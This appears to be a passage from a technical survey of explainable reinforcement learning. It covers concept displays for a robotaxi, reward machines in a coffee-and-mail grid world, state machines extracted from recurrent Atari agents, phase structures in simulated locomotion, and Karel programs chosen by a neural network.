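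The studies in the *Nature* version test whether people can predict what the car will do, which is a more demanding measure. The Rundown describes two of them. One had 9 experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. The other, on situational awareness, compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and analysed data from 99 participants who had passed attention checks. In both, people predicted the car's behaviour better with the concepts, and in the larger study this included surprising events. MIT News reports that the improvements were significant.

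Speed and steering are a good comparison because they gave both groups on-screen information relevant to the car's next move, unlike in Vamshi and Yang's racing-car study. The concepts still helped more than speed and steering did.

The larger study's recordings came from public roads in Las Vegas, where a person was driving the car manually, so CW-Net's concepts can't have caused the car's movements. This changes what the study can show about faithfulness. To the extent that participants were predicting those movements, the concepts helped by describing the traffic accurately, or at least accurately often enough. Being faithful to a planner that was not in control would have made no difference. Faithfulness did matter in the track episodes, but those involved far fewer people.

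None of the studies measured crashes. The closest result to a safety outcome is that the driver became more cautious near the cyclist, and MIT News suggests that a driver with this knowledge could slow down or take over earlier. Drivers might not do so in time, because they would need to notice the displayed probability, compare it with the road and act within the few seconds before the backup system brakes or fails to. According to The Rundown, the researchers' project page says that drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities and that a production display must not distract them. The page describes CW-Net as a proof of concept, tested with one type of planner in a limited set of scenarios.

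The time limit hardly applies to engineers, who can replay a recorded stop, change one concept at a time and see whether the planner's choice changes. In the cone episode, the team ran a similar test on the road by moving an object and driving past again. The display had given them a reason to doubt that the object was the cause.

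## Tasks written as state machines: the coffee-and-mail world

The robotaxi's display named the situation its planner was reacting to, but it didn't show what the car had already done or what it would do next. An explanation by subtasks needs both. Designers can provide them by writing the subtasks and transitions into the task before training. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the reward machine, a state machine that determines when the agent receives reward. The aim was to speed up learning by letting the agent use the structure of the reward program, which somebody has to write anyway. The resulting state machine also happens to be easy to read.

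The main example is an office drawn as a grid. The agent moves one cell at a time, picks up coffee or mail by entering a marked cell, and delivers it by entering the office cell. Some cells contain decorations, which break if the agent steps on them.

### From positions to events

A reward machine does not work with positions or camera images. It works with a short list of named events, such as "coffee", "mail" and "office". A labelling function L turns each step in the world into events:

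σ = L(s, a, s′)

Here s is the state before the action a, s′ is the state after it, and σ is the set of events that occurred in that step. On most steps σ is empty. In the grid, L only looks up what is in the agent's cell, but on a real robot L would be a perception system.

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define the machine by five parts:

- U, a finite set of machine states. These are stages of the task, separate from the state s of the world.
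- u₀, the stage in which the task begins.
- F, the final stages, which end the task.
- δᵤ(u, σ), the next stage, given the current stage u and the events σ.
- δᵣ(u, σ), the reward for that step.

The agent's policy, π(a | s, u), depends on both the state of the world, s, and the stage, u. The stage provides the memory that the delivery robot needed when it was beside its charger.

A finite set of stages can express sequences, loops, choices and prohibitions such as "never break a decoration", but not rules that need unlimited counting, such as a reward for visiting the coffee machine exactly as often as the mail room. In this design people write the state machine, though researchers have also recovered state machines from trained networks and learned them from demonstrations.

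### One run through the machine

The task is to fetch coffee and mail, in either order, and then go to the office. The state machine for this task has five stages and five transitions.

| Current stage | Event | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has nothing | coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| Has nothing | mail | Has mail | 0 |
| Has coffee | mail | Has both | 0 |
| Has mail | coffee | Has both | 0 |
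| Has both | office | Finished | 1 |

Any other event leaves the stage unchanged and earns no reward. If the agent enters the office with only the coffee, it still has to fetch the mail and come back.

*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2024) gives a sample run in which the agent reaches the coffee at step 9, the mail at step 15 and the office at step 27. The state machine divides the run as follows.

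| Steps | Current subtask | Event that ends it | Next subtask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–9 | Get coffee or mail | coffee | Get mail |
| 10–15 | Get mail | mail | Go to the office |
| 16–27 | Go to the office | office | None, reward of 1 |

Someone who sees the agent walk away from the office at step 12 can read the reason in the second row.

### A policy for each stage or for each transition

The 2018 method of Toro Icarte and colleagues learns a separate policy for each stage. Each policy is based on a Q-function, which estimates the return from each action. After every step, the program updates the Q-functions of all stages, including those the agent is not in. For each stage, it works out what reward and next stage the same step would have produced if the agent had been in that stage. If the agent wanders into the office while looking for coffee, the update helps the program learn how to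 reach the office in the "has both" stage, but it changes the "has coffee" and "has nothing" policies little. When the Q-functions are tables, the method converges to the best possible behaviour.

However, the policy for "has nothing" has no named target. It was trained to earn the final reward as soon as possible, and it may send the agent towards the coffee from one cell and towards the mail from the next.

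The 2020 paper adds a hierarchical method that learns a policy for each transition. For the coffee-and-mail machine, it learns nine policies, five for the transitions in the table and four for staying in a stage. The policy for moving from "has nothing" to "has coffee" receives a bonus when it triggers that transition and can incur a penalty for triggering a different one. A high-level policy chooses among the transitions available in the current stage. An explanation can therefore refer to each choice by a name, such as "get coffee".

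These named policies can slow down the whole task because each one is trained to finish its own subtask as fast as possible. In the office, the coffee policy goes to the nearest coffee machine even if using another would make the whole route to the office shorter. Toro Icarte and colleagues measured this effect with a simulated running robot that had to shuttle between two points. The hierarchical agent ran past each point at full speed before it could turn around and completed about 6 laps. A single policy that took the stage of the task as an input learned to slow down before turning and completed about 9 laps.

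On a task that only required running forwards through a series of points, the hierarchical agent did best, since reaching each point quickly was also good for the whole run. The performance lost by using named targets therefore depends on how much the end of one subtask affects the next. *T4NMTD* (Miao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also divides tasks by transitions, and intervenes in the subtask policies during training to make them less short-sighted.

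### Coffee first or mail first?

The machine allows both orders and gives no indication of which one the agent will take. Han and colleagues criticise reward machines for this. In their own method, people supply the events and the labelling function but no machine, and the agent learns how to put the subtasks together. It has two policies:

p = π_high(s, h)

a = π_low(s, p)

Here h is the list of subtasks completed so far, in order, and p is the subtask to pursue now. The low-level policy earns a reward for completing whichever subtask it is given, and the high-level policy learns from the reward for the whole task. Because π_high takes the state s as input, its choice can depend on where the agent starts. In the demonstration, it chose coffee first from one starting position and mail first from another, and in both cases the order it chose was the shorter one.

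Going to the nearer item first isn't always best. Suppose the coffee is 4 steps from the start and the mail 5, with 7 steps between them. The office is 3 steps from the coffee and 10 from the mail. Getting the coffee first takes 4 + 7 + 10 = 21 steps, while getting the mail first takes 5 + 7 + 3 = 15. A display reading "current subtask: mail" would help a user who sees the agent pass up the nearer coffee, but the user would still have to work out why the agent is getting the mail first.

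Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that the high-level policy in their 2020 reward-machine paper can already learn to fetch the coffee or the mail first, depending on which is closer. So the diagram doesn't specify the order, but agents trained with it may have a named choice that does. Han and colleagues remove the need for a person to write the machine. Their agent learned faster than the methods they compared it with in seven of eight test tasks. The exception was the simplest task, fetching only coffee, where inferring a machine from experience worked better.

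The explanation gives the subtasks already completed, the current one, and a plan for the rest. The first two come directly from the inputs and output of the high-level policy. The program finds the plan by searching a tree of subtask sequences recorded during training. It starts from the current subtask and looks for the shortest sequence that led to a reward.

This works well with coffee and mail because only one sensible continuation remains once the agent has chosen its first item. In another of their tasks, the agent collects four packages from the corners of the map before going to the office. After the first package, the other three can be collected in six orders (3 × 2 × 1), all with the same number of subtasks. The search returns whichever order it finds first, and the high-level policy may choose a different one. Han and colleagues call the plan an estimate and don't report how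 often agents followed it.

### When every order is possible

If an agent can complete N subtasks in any order, an ordinary reward machine needs 2ᴺ stages, one for every set of subtasks the agent may have completed. Five subtasks need 32 stages and can be done in 120 orders, while eight need 256 stages and can be done in 40,320 orders. A complete diagram of that size would be hard to learn from and useless as an explanation.

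In *Hierarchies of Reward Machines*, Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues (2022) let one machine call another, as a program calls a subroutine. In their crafting game, the machine for making a book calls one machine for paper and one for leather, in either order. When the paper machine finishes, control returns to the book machine. At any moment, the list of unfinished calls explains the agent's activity at several levels. For example, the agent may be waiting for a particular event because it is making paper, and making paper because it needs a book.

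Suppose each of the five errands consists of four events in a fixed order, and the agent finishes one errand before starting another. A flat machine needs three intermediate stages for each errand, with separate copies for each of the 16 sets of other errands that may already be complete. That makes 5 × 16 × 3 = 240 intermediate stages, or 272 with the 32 from before. In a hierarchy, the top machine still has 32 stages, but each errand has a single machine with five stages, so the total is 32 + 5 × 5 = 57.

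The hierarchy removes the copies but keeps the 2ᴺ stages at the top. In small tasks it saves no stages. By the same count, the book needs 9 stages in a flat machine and 11 in a hierarchy. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the flat machine can be exponentially larger than the hierarchy. In their experiments, learning a hierarchy from experience was feasible in some cases where learning the equivalent flat machine was not.

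*Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of policies instead. Each stage in its coupled reward machines is labelled with the remaining subtasks. The agent occupies several coupled stages at once, one for each subtask it could do next, and all stages with the same next subtask share a policy. Five errands then need five policies, although the labels still cover every set of remaining errands. In the paper's box-delivery tests, ordinary reward machines ran out of memory with more than five boxes.

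Sharing a policy could make the agent short-sighted again, like the running robot, because the policy for one errand is the same whatever comes next. Levina and colleagues counter this by making the reward for a subtask depend on the length of the whole episode.

Coupled machines also give a reason for the order of subtasks. For each coupled stage, the program keeps an estimate η of the number of steps to the end of the task. In an example with two boxes, η is 12 for fetching box 1 first and 10 for fetching box 2 first, so the agent fetches box 2 first. Saying that this saves two steps explains the choice better than just naming the box. But η depends only on the stage, not on the agent's position. In the delivery tests, the agent always started from the same cell. If it could start anywhere, the choice would also have to depend on its position, as it does in Han and colleagues' high-level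 policy.

### What explicit transitions let people check

People can check some properties of a reward machine without running the agent. In the coffee-and-mail table, every path to the reward passes through both "coffee" and "mail", so an agent can't earn it by delivering only one of them. Checking can also reveal mistakes, such as conflicting transitions. If the coffee and the mail are in the same cell, both events occur in one step, and the first two rows prescribe different next stages. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues require that at most one transition applies at a time. The designer could change the conditions to "coffee without mail" and "mail without coffee", and add a transition to "has both" for when the agent gets them together.

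Explicit transitions also make it possible to calculate a success rate for the whole task from those of its parts. Suppose a task has five subtasks in a row, and let Eᵢ be the set of states in which subtask i may begin. If the policy for subtask i, started from any state in Eᵢ, finishes in Eᵢ₊₁ with probability at least 0.98, then the agent completes the whole task with probability at least

0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.904

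The calculation doesn't require the outcomes of the subtasks to be independent, because the 0.98 holds wherever in Eᵢ the previous subtask ended. It does assume that the state contains everything relevant to what happens next and that the agent detects the end of each subtask correctly.

The condition is demanding because it must hold "from any state". A test usually measures average success over starting states, and an average of 0.98 is a much weaker guarantee. Suppose a policy always succeeds from 96% of its training starts and half the time from the other 4%, which are near a doorway. Its average is 0.98. If the previous subtask always ends in that doorway, the policy will succeed only half the time in use, and the whole task will succeed about 46% of the time.

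The lower bound also falls as the task gets longer, just as a surrogate's small errors compound over many steps. With fifty subtasks, each would have to succeed with probability 0.998 to keep the bound at 0.90.

Delgrange, Avni and colleagues (2025) combine subtask policies this way in *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees*. An agent must cross a building full of moving adversaries. People supply a map of the rooms and a goal written as a logical formula, such as "eventually reach room t". Reinforcement learning produces policies for leaving a room in a given direction without getting caught. An algorithm then builds a planner, which picks an exit each time the agent enters a room. This step is called synthesis because the algorithm constructs the planner from the formula and the map instead of learning it by trial and error.

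To compare routes, the planner multiplies a value for each room along the way. The value is close to the probability of leaving the room safely by the chosen exit, but it shrinks the longer the agent takes. If the agent is certain to leave by that exit in three steps, the value is γ³, so a route through two such rooms has a value of γ⁶, or about 0.94 with γ = 0.99. The planner also has to track which door the agent entered by, because a policy that is safe from one door may be fatal from another.

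The doorway problem appears here too. During training the agent may start anywhere in a room, but in use it starts at a door, with adversaries wherever they are. Delgrange and colleagues prove that guarantees for separate rooms carry over to the whole building if training covers the states the agent will visit when the policies run together, and if the agent has an accurate learned model of the situations in which it enters each room. Any inaccuracy in that model, which they call the entrance loss, widens the guaranteed margin of error.

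In their experiments, the guarantee is too loose to be informative. For a single policy, the difference between the predicted and the true value is at most

L / (ξ · (1 − γ))

where L is the error of the learned model and ξ is the share of steps the agent spends being reset between episodes. Their estimates of L run from 0.32 to 0.78. Since ξ is at most 1 and γ is 0.99, even the smallest L gives a margin of at least 32. Both values lie between 0 and 1, so a margin of 32 excludes nothing.

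In an eight-room map for the video game Doom, the agent reached its goal in 89% of runs with 8 initial adversaries, 78% with 14 and 39% with 20, using the same policies each time. The predicted values were close to the measured ones. With 8 adversaries, for example, the predicted value was 0.242 and the measured value was 0.234. The predictions were much worse in a grid world. With nine rooms and three lives, the predicted value was 0.434 and the measured value was 0.010, although the agent reached the goal in 70% of runs. With 49 rooms and seven lives, it reached the goal in less than 3% of runs.

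### Wrong events and missing events

A false label has longer-lasting effects in a reward machine than on the robotaxi's display. The phantom stopped vehicle could disappear from the display as soon as the classifier's output was correct, but if the labelling function wrongly outputs "coffee", the machine moves to "has coffee" and has no transition back. The agent then fetches the mail, goes to the office without coffee and still receives its reward. The explanation for every step after the error is based on the false label.

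Small error rates in the labelling function add up over a run. Suppose it falsely reports each of the three events in 1% of steps, independently. In Han and colleagues' sample run, a false "coffee" would matter during the 8 steps before the real one, a false "mail" during 14 steps, and a false "office" during the 11 steps between the mail and the real arrival. The chance of at least one harmful error is therefore 1 − 0.99³³, or about 28%. The problem is worse if the false reports all occur in one place, because training will reward the agent for going there.

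Work on reward machines commonly assumes correct labels, and Levina and colleagues state this assumption. *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (2024) instead deals with learning reward machines from labels that contain errors.

Even when every label is correct, the state machine can't respond to an event that the designer hasn't named. If the agent spills the coffee on the way to the mail room, the table has no row for the spill, so the stage remains "has coffee". (The box-delivery world avoids this with a rule that the agent can't drop a box.) The table also has no event for broken decorations, so an agent could trample all of them and still earn full reward. The designer can fix this by adding an event that ends the task without reward, as Toro Icarte and colleagues do in a version of the office task, but must first recognize that the agent might break the decorations.

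### Inside a subtask

The machine shows why the agent is looking for the mail at step 12, but not why it turned left. That decision comes from the policy for the current stage. In the small office, this policy is a table of numbers, one for each cell and action. In a harder test world with moving coloured balls, Toro Icarte and colleagues used a neural network with six hidden layers for each stage. The explanation is then a readable diagram of stages, each with a black-box policy.

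The name of a subtask can suggest more than the policy has learned. "Get mail" describes the event that training rewarded, but the office map stayed the same throughout the experiments, so the policy could earn that reward by learning the route to one cell. If someone moved the mail to another room, such a policy would still go to the old cell, and the state machine would remain in "has coffee" with "get mail" as the current subtask. Moving the mail would show whether the policy had learned to find the mail or only to reach that cell.

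## State machines extracted from trained recurrent agents

In the coffee-and-mail world, people wrote the state machine before training. Most agents are trained without one, but an agent that remembers anything about its task must store it somewhere, and researchers have tried to extract a state machine from that memory. The memory is usually the hidden state of a recurrent network, a list of numbers that the network passes from each time step to the next. At each step, the network updates the hidden state using the new observation, and the updated state determines the action.

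A trained recurrent agent is technically already a finite state machine. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (2026) points out that a computer stores numbers with finite precision, so the agent's memory can take only finitely many values. But a memory of 32 numbers with 32 bits each has 2¹⁰²⁴ possible values, so a diagram is useful only if a far smaller machine can do the same job.

### From hidden numbers to a table

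Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, looked for such machines in agents that play Atari games. Their method has six steps:

1. Run the trained agent and record its hidden state and its encoded observation at every step. Some of the actions are random, so that the record also covers unusual situations.
2. Train two small networks, one for hidden states and one for observations. Each squeezes its input through units that can only be −1, 0 or +1, and then reconstructs the input from those values.
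3. Insert both networks into the agent, so that everything it remembers or sees has to pass through the three-valued units.
4. If the agent now plays worse, fine-tune it to match the original agent's probabilities for all actions. This worked more reliably than copying only the chosen action.
5. Run the altered agent and list every transition: the memory code, the observation code, the next memory code and the action. Each distinct code becomes one symbol.
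6. Merge equivalent states with a standard algorithm from 1959, and merge observations that always have the same effect.

The middle value, 0, needs some help. The usual tanh function is steepest at zero, so few outputs settle there. Koul and colleagues used

φ(x) = 1.5 · tanh(x) + 0.5 · tanh(−3x)

whose slope at zero is 1.5 − 1.5 = 0. The curve is therefore flat around the middle value.

The first experiments used small artificial tasks with known answers. One task needed only the current observation, another only a count of the steps so far, and another both. The method recovered the exact smallest machine in 11 of 12 runs.

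### Four states for a perfect game of Pong

The table shows the Atari results with 64 three-valued units for memory and 100 for observations.

| Game | Original score | Score after discretising | States before merging | States after merging | Observations after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 380 | 4 | 12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 49 | 33 | 1 |
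| Boxing | 100 | 100 | 1,173 | 13 | 79 |
| Breakout | 773 | 423 | 1,898 | 8 | 30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,335 | 1,495 | 8 | 29 |

The 64 memory units could form about 3 × 10³⁰ codes, but the Pong agent used 380. With other numbers of units, the merged Pong machine had only three states.

Koul and colleagues used these machines to work out what each agent needs its memory for. In the three-state Pong machine, each observation leads to the same next state whatever the current state, so they concluded the agent doesn't need memory. The Bowling and Freeway machines have only one observation symbol, so those agents ignore the screen. The Freeway agent presses "up" at every step, while the Bowling agent plays a fixed opening and then repeats a loop. The other three agents appeared to use both memory and observations.

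In Breakout, the player has to press "fire" to continue after clearing the first wall of bricks. The inserted networks reconstructed such rare moments poorly, so the agent never pressed the button and lost points when the game timed out. As on the power network, the method failed in a rare situation because it was built around frequent ones.

### How merging hides decisions

Koul and Fern later re-examined the approach with two colleagues in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul et al., 2020). They looked at the game frames that led into a single merged state. In Pong and Bowling, these frames showed moments that a person would describe quite differently. In Ms. Pac-Man, one merged state covered the start of the game, a ghost about to catch the player, and a nearly empty board. They found it very hard to say what such a state was for.

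The merging algorithm preserves only the recorded actions, so it can merge states with different meanings. Suppose the agent moves up in both state 40 and state 200, but has received only observation A in state 40 and only observation B in state 200. No recorded transition distinguishes the two states, so the algorithm may merge them, even if one belongs to a serve and the other to a rally.

This probably explains much of the Pong result. One of Danesh and colleagues' Pong machines had 383 states and 369 observations before merging, so most observations can only have occurred in one place. Almost any two states with the same action can then merge, and the result tends towards one state per action. The agent had three actions, and the smallest machine had three states. The finding that Pong needs no memory may therefore reflect how rarely observations recurred in the record.

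Merging can also create decision points, which Danesh and colleagues define as states where the next state depends on the observation. One Boxing machine had 1,274 states and no decision points, so the agent followed a fixed sequence of states whatever it observed. After merging, the machine had 19 states, all of which were decision points.

Merging may even reduce reward where the environment varies. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, one machine scored 204.9 before merging and 147 after. Some of the difference could be chance, but the drop is consistent with merging states that agreed on the recorded flights but should have acted differently on new ones.

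### Removing branches instead of merging states

Danesh and colleagues start from the unmerged machine and simplify only its diagram, which leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged and keeps the decision points visible. They replace each run of states without branches with one arrow labelled with the run's length, unroll loops that the agent passes through only once, combine parallel arrows, and hide the stretches at the start and end of a game when actions have no effect.

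To see what drives a decision, they take two observations that lead to different branches and calculate how much each pixel contributes to the difference between the two observations' codes. They then test whether the decision matters, using a method they call functional pruning. Starting with the least used branch, they delete it, send the agent down the most used branch instead, and measure the score. If the score doesn't drop, the branch stays deleted.

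The Pong diagram had one decision point, which the agent reached once per rally before entering one of three loops. The agent had learned separate loops for odd and even rounds, in which the ball starts in very slightly different places. The pictures from the two kinds of round were almost identical. The pixels that mattered were around the ball and the tips of the paddles, so a viewer of an ordinary heat map might have wrongly concluded that the agent was aiming. After Danesh and colleagues deleted all but one loop, the agent still won 21–0.

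This reverses the earlier reading of Pong, based on the merged machine, that the agent reacts to the screen and needs no memory. The pruned machine plays from memory and doesn't need the screen. The same thing happened in all seven Atari games tested. The Ms. Pac-Man machine had 34 decision points before pruning and none after, and its score rose from 3,060 to 3,080. Agents trained with a different learning algorithm gave the same result.

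Pruning shows what an agent needs, which can differ from what it uses. The original Pong agent, for example, responded to the ball's starting position though it didn't need to. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by whether the temperature is an odd or even number. Their Atari games were also deterministic, so a fixed sequence of actions that won once would always win. They acknowledge this, but had still expected the agents to make meaningful use of their observations.

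Observations did matter in the control tasks, which start differently each time. For CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, pruning left four states and two decision points. The agent pushes left until the pole's velocity crosses a threshold and then pushes right, a policy that is easy to understand and makes physical sense. The machines for Lunar Lander were much harder to read. One had 1,426 states and 195 decision points, and 184 of those decision points remained after pruning. In Atari games with added randomness, most of the states in each new game had not occurred in the others, so there was little shared structure to draw.

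### Running the machine in the agent's place

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) raises a more basic objection, that researchers treat the extracted state machine as equivalent to the original agent even though extraction changes the agent. The original agent acts as if it were following the state machine, but doesn't work that way internally.

Koul and colleagues reply that earlier methods produced a machine separate from the network, while theirs puts the discrete values inside the network, so the altered agent can play in place of the original. The altered agent's memory then does move between the listed states. If the original agent keeps playing, the machine is only a surrogate for it. Replacing the original works well for Pong, where discretising did not lower the score, but in Breakout it would lower the score by 45%.

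The deployed agent also has to be the same machine that people read. Pruning the diagram changes the agent it describes, so an explanation based on a pruned diagram is faithful only if the pruned agent is the one that plays. The agent may also meet a combination of memory and observation that never occurred in the record. The altered network will still compute a next state, but the table has no row for that combination. Even when every row is right, a neural network still determines which pictures count as "observation 7".

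In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) avoid these gaps by working on planning problems with a known model and a finite list of observations. They train a recurrent agent, then train a second network, whose memory has only a few states, to imitate it. They feed every combination of memory state and observation into the second network and record the probabilities of each action and each next memory state. The resulting table replaces the agent. Because the model is known, a verification program can calculate the table's expected performance instead of estimating it from test runs.

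On a drone problem with 520,000 states, the recurrent agent scored 0.61 in simulation, and the extracted controller, with three memory states, had a calculated score of 0.58. A leading conventional planner reached 0.40. The loss was larger when one controller was used for thousands of variants of an environment. In one such problem, the gap between the agent and the controller widened as the agent improved. The imitating network matched the agent when the researchers let it use continuous memory, so the small number of states caused the gap.

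A controller with three memory states can still be too large for a person to read. One problem has 158,000 observations, so the controller's table can have up to 474,000 rows. A program can check such a table, but the checks apply only to the table, not to the original network. Similarly, *Differentiable Exact Learning* states that proofs about its extracted controllers carry over to the original network only under extra conditions.

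The objection is much weaker if the agent is built with discrete memory. In *Remember what you did?* (2026), a robot's action network receives information about the past only as a code from a learned list. This was a practical choice, because robots that received the full continuous memory generalised worse.

### Phases of a running robot

Researchers have since applied the idea to agents with no memory. *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies* (Yasui, Matsuki and Sato, 2026) studies HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that runs in two dimensions. Its policy turns 17 measurements of the body into six joint torques. Because the network is not recurrent, the states of the extracted machine are groups of similar body positions and movements rather than memory states. The researchers call these groups phases.

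They recorded 5,000 steps, reduced each set of measurements to a point on a plane, and clustered the points. To choose the number of clusters, they minimised the uncertainty about which phase comes next:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) Σⱼ p(j | i) · log p(j | i)

Here p(i) is the share of steps in phase i, and p(j | i) is how often phase j follows phase i. The minimum was at ten phases.

| Phase | The researchers' description | Usual next phase |
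|---|---|---|
| 0 | In the air, legs spread | 1 (74%) |
| 1 | Front leg touches the ground | 2 (98%) |
| 2 | Rear leg pulls in | 3 (95%) |
| 3 | Rear leg pulls in further | 4 (98%) |
| 4 | Body leans back | 5 (87%) |
| 5 | Rises into the air | 0 (51%) or 6 (45%) |
| 6 | In the air, leaning further back | 7 (79%) |
| 7 | Rear leg or both legs land | 8 (nearly 100%) |
| 8 | Rises again | 9 (92%) |
| 9 | Continues to rise | 0 (76%) |

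The robot therefore has a short stride through phases 0 to 5 and a longer one with an extra landing. Most phases last only about one time step, so they are closer to snapshots of the movement than to subtasks.

Yasui and colleagues clustered only measurements of the body, not the network's internal activity, so their results don't show that the policy has acquired this structure internally, as they conclude. A clockwork toy that runs would also have phases, without having learned anything. The Markov-model surrogates of the investment agents likewise described behaviour from the outside.

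For each phase, they fitted a surrogate that predicts each torque by adding up separate contributions from the 17 measurements. R² ranged from 0.90 for phase 5 down to 0.61 for the front-leg landing, where the surrogate leaves 39% of the variation in the torques unexplained. They argue that it can still show which measurements matter most, but didn't test this.

The table gives phase 5 two likely successors, phases 0 and 6, but no condition for choosing between them. To find one, Yasui and colleagues fitted separate surrogates to the steps that led to each. The body's pitching speed contributed more to the torques before phase 6 than before phase 0, so they infer that the policy uses it to choose the branch. But a body pitching backwards may lean further back whatever the policy does. They could distinguish between the two explanations by changing only the pitching speed that the policy receives,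 not the simulated body itself, and checking whether the next phase changes.

Two months later, the same three researchers reported in *Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026) that the method failed to find consistent phases for two other simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the two-legged Walker2D. The method could put two similar postures into one phase even when the robot did different things next. It could also make the next phase look predictable by choosing phases so long that the robot nearly always stayed in the current one.

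Their new version therefore clusters each step together with its action, the next state and the next action, and chooses the number of phases using a score that is higher when phases lead to predictable successors. The score rose from 0.17 to 0.46 for Ant but only from 0.007 to 0.023 for Walker2D. Part of the rise was to be expected because only the new version optimises this score, but the richer description of each step helped even without the new score.

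The score also favours very short phases. As printed, it multiplies the probability of leaving a phase by the probability of going to the most common next one. A phase that lasts one time step and always has the same successor scores 1 × 1 = 1. If the phase lasts ten time steps on average, it scores 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, even though its successor is just as certain. A walking robot may well keep one foot on the ground for ten time steps, and the score then favours cutting that natural phase into pieces. The number of phases also varies between random seeds. Over ten seeds, the original method found 8.0 phases on average for HalfCheetah, with a standard deviation of 1.8.

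### Where the names come from

None of the algorithms in this section names the states or phases it finds. Koul and colleagues left their states as numbers and left interpreting them for future work. Yasui and colleagues drew the robot at a few randomly chosen steps from each phase and described what they saw. Their second paper also relies on pictures.

Other researchers use AI models to do the naming. *ATLAS* (Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues, 2026) has a language model sort the actions and observations of language-model agents into named categories, then learns a state machine by merging states with similar futures. *Behavior Graphs* (Bauer, Thumm and colleagues, 2026) clusters recordings of robot arms by the robots' encoding of their visual input. A model that handles images and text captions each cluster from sample pictures, then checks all the captions for consistency. The arrows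 between clusters are labelled with probabilities, not conditions.

Bauer and colleagues also tested their graphs with 18 participants, who studied robot recordings either as a graph or as plain videos and decided what kind of extra training data would help the robot most. Participants reported 38% less effort with the graphs, and 16 of the 18 chose the graph when given the choice. Their decisions were about equally good with either display.

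This shows that the graphs are convenient, but not that the captions are right. Participants could click on any part of the graph and watch the videos behind it, so they could have made good decisions with poor captions or none. A separate test gives some reason for doubt. The researchers compared the clusters with subtask boundaries estimated from when the gripper opened and closed, and the settings they used for their other experiments scored 0.16, where 1 is a perfect match.

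Nobody in these studies tested whether the names were accurate. This would be easy to test for HalfCheetah, because the simulator can report which parts of the robot are touching the ground. If "front leg touches the ground" is a good name for phase 1, the front foot should touch the ground during most of the 622 steps in that phase and seldom during phase 0.

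## Readable subtasks or readable transitions: program modes and a robot automaton

The state machines extracted from the Atari agents had no names for their subtasks or transitions. Two other systems build part of the explanation into the controller. In the Program Machine Policy, each subtask is a short program that a person can read, and a neural network chooses the next program. In the Emergent Neural Automaton Policy, or ENAP, a state machine sets out the phases of a robot's task and the transitions between them, and a neural network adjusts every movement.

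### A subtask written as a program

*Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework* (2024) describes the first system. Lin, Lee and colleagues had posted it in November 2023 as the Program Machine Policy, in which the programs are the modes of a state machine.

Their agent is Karel, a simple robot in a grid world. It can move forward one cell, turn left or right, and pick up or put down a marker. Programs combine these actions with loops, "if" conditions and a few tests, such as whether the cell ahead is free. One of the examples is:

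```
while markerPresent():
    pickMarker()
    move()
```

Suppose Karel stands at the start of a row of five cells, facing along it, with markers in cells 1, 2, 3 and 5. The test succeeds in each of the first three cells, so Karel picks up the marker there and moves on. In cell 4 the test fails and the program ends after six actions, leaving the marker in cell 5. A reader can also predict from the program that Karel would have stopped in cell 2 after two actions if that cell had been empty, whereas answering the same question about a neural network would need an experiment.

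### Finding programs that work together

Lin and colleagues do not write the programs by hand. They first train a network on 35,000 randomly generated programs, so that every program corresponds to a list of 256 numbers and nearby lists stand for programs that behave similarly. They then search among the lists:

1. Start from a random list and make 64 variants by adding noise.
2. Turn each variant back into a program, run it and record the reward.
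3. Average the best 5% of the lists and continue from there, for up to 1,000 rounds.

Repeating this search would often find much the same program again. To prevent that, they multiply a candidate's score by

diversity = 1 / (1 + eˢ)

where s is the candidate's highest similarity to a program already selected, on a scale from −1 to 1. An exact copy has s = 1 and keeps 27% of its score, while an unrelated program has s = 0 and keeps 50%. A copy therefore has to earn almost 1.9 times as much reward to win.

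The programs must also work in combination. A program that collects markers gets no reward on an empty field until another program has put markers there. The search therefore runs each candidate in random sequences with the programs already selected and scores it by the average reward. The method keeps the best program from ten searches, then looks for the next one. The final set has three or five programs, depending on the task.

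Both additions raised the score on a task called Farmer, where Karel has to fill a field with markers and then collect them all, for ten rounds. The complete method scored 0.62 out of 1. It scored 0.14 without the diversity factor and 0.03 without the test in combination.

### A neural network chooses the next program

When a program ends, a neural network (the chooser) receives the whole grid and the name of the program that just ran. It assigns a probability to each program and to stopping altogether. Lin and colleagues train it by reinforcement learning, treating each program as one large action whose reward is the total Karel earned while the program ran. The chooser can't interrupt a program, but a limit on the number of calls stops one that runs too long.

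They tested the policy on five tasks that can take thousands of steps. In Seesaw, Karel shuttles between two rooms to collect markers, and in Up-N-Down it does so on a staircase. In Inf-DoorKey, it moves through four rooms, and picking up or placing a marker in one opens the way to the next. In Inf-Harvester, new markers keep appearing while Karel clears a field. The table shows average scores over five random seeds.

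| Policy | Seesaw | Up-N-Down | Farmer | Inf-DoorKey | Inf-Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs with trained chooser | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Same programs, chosen at random | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
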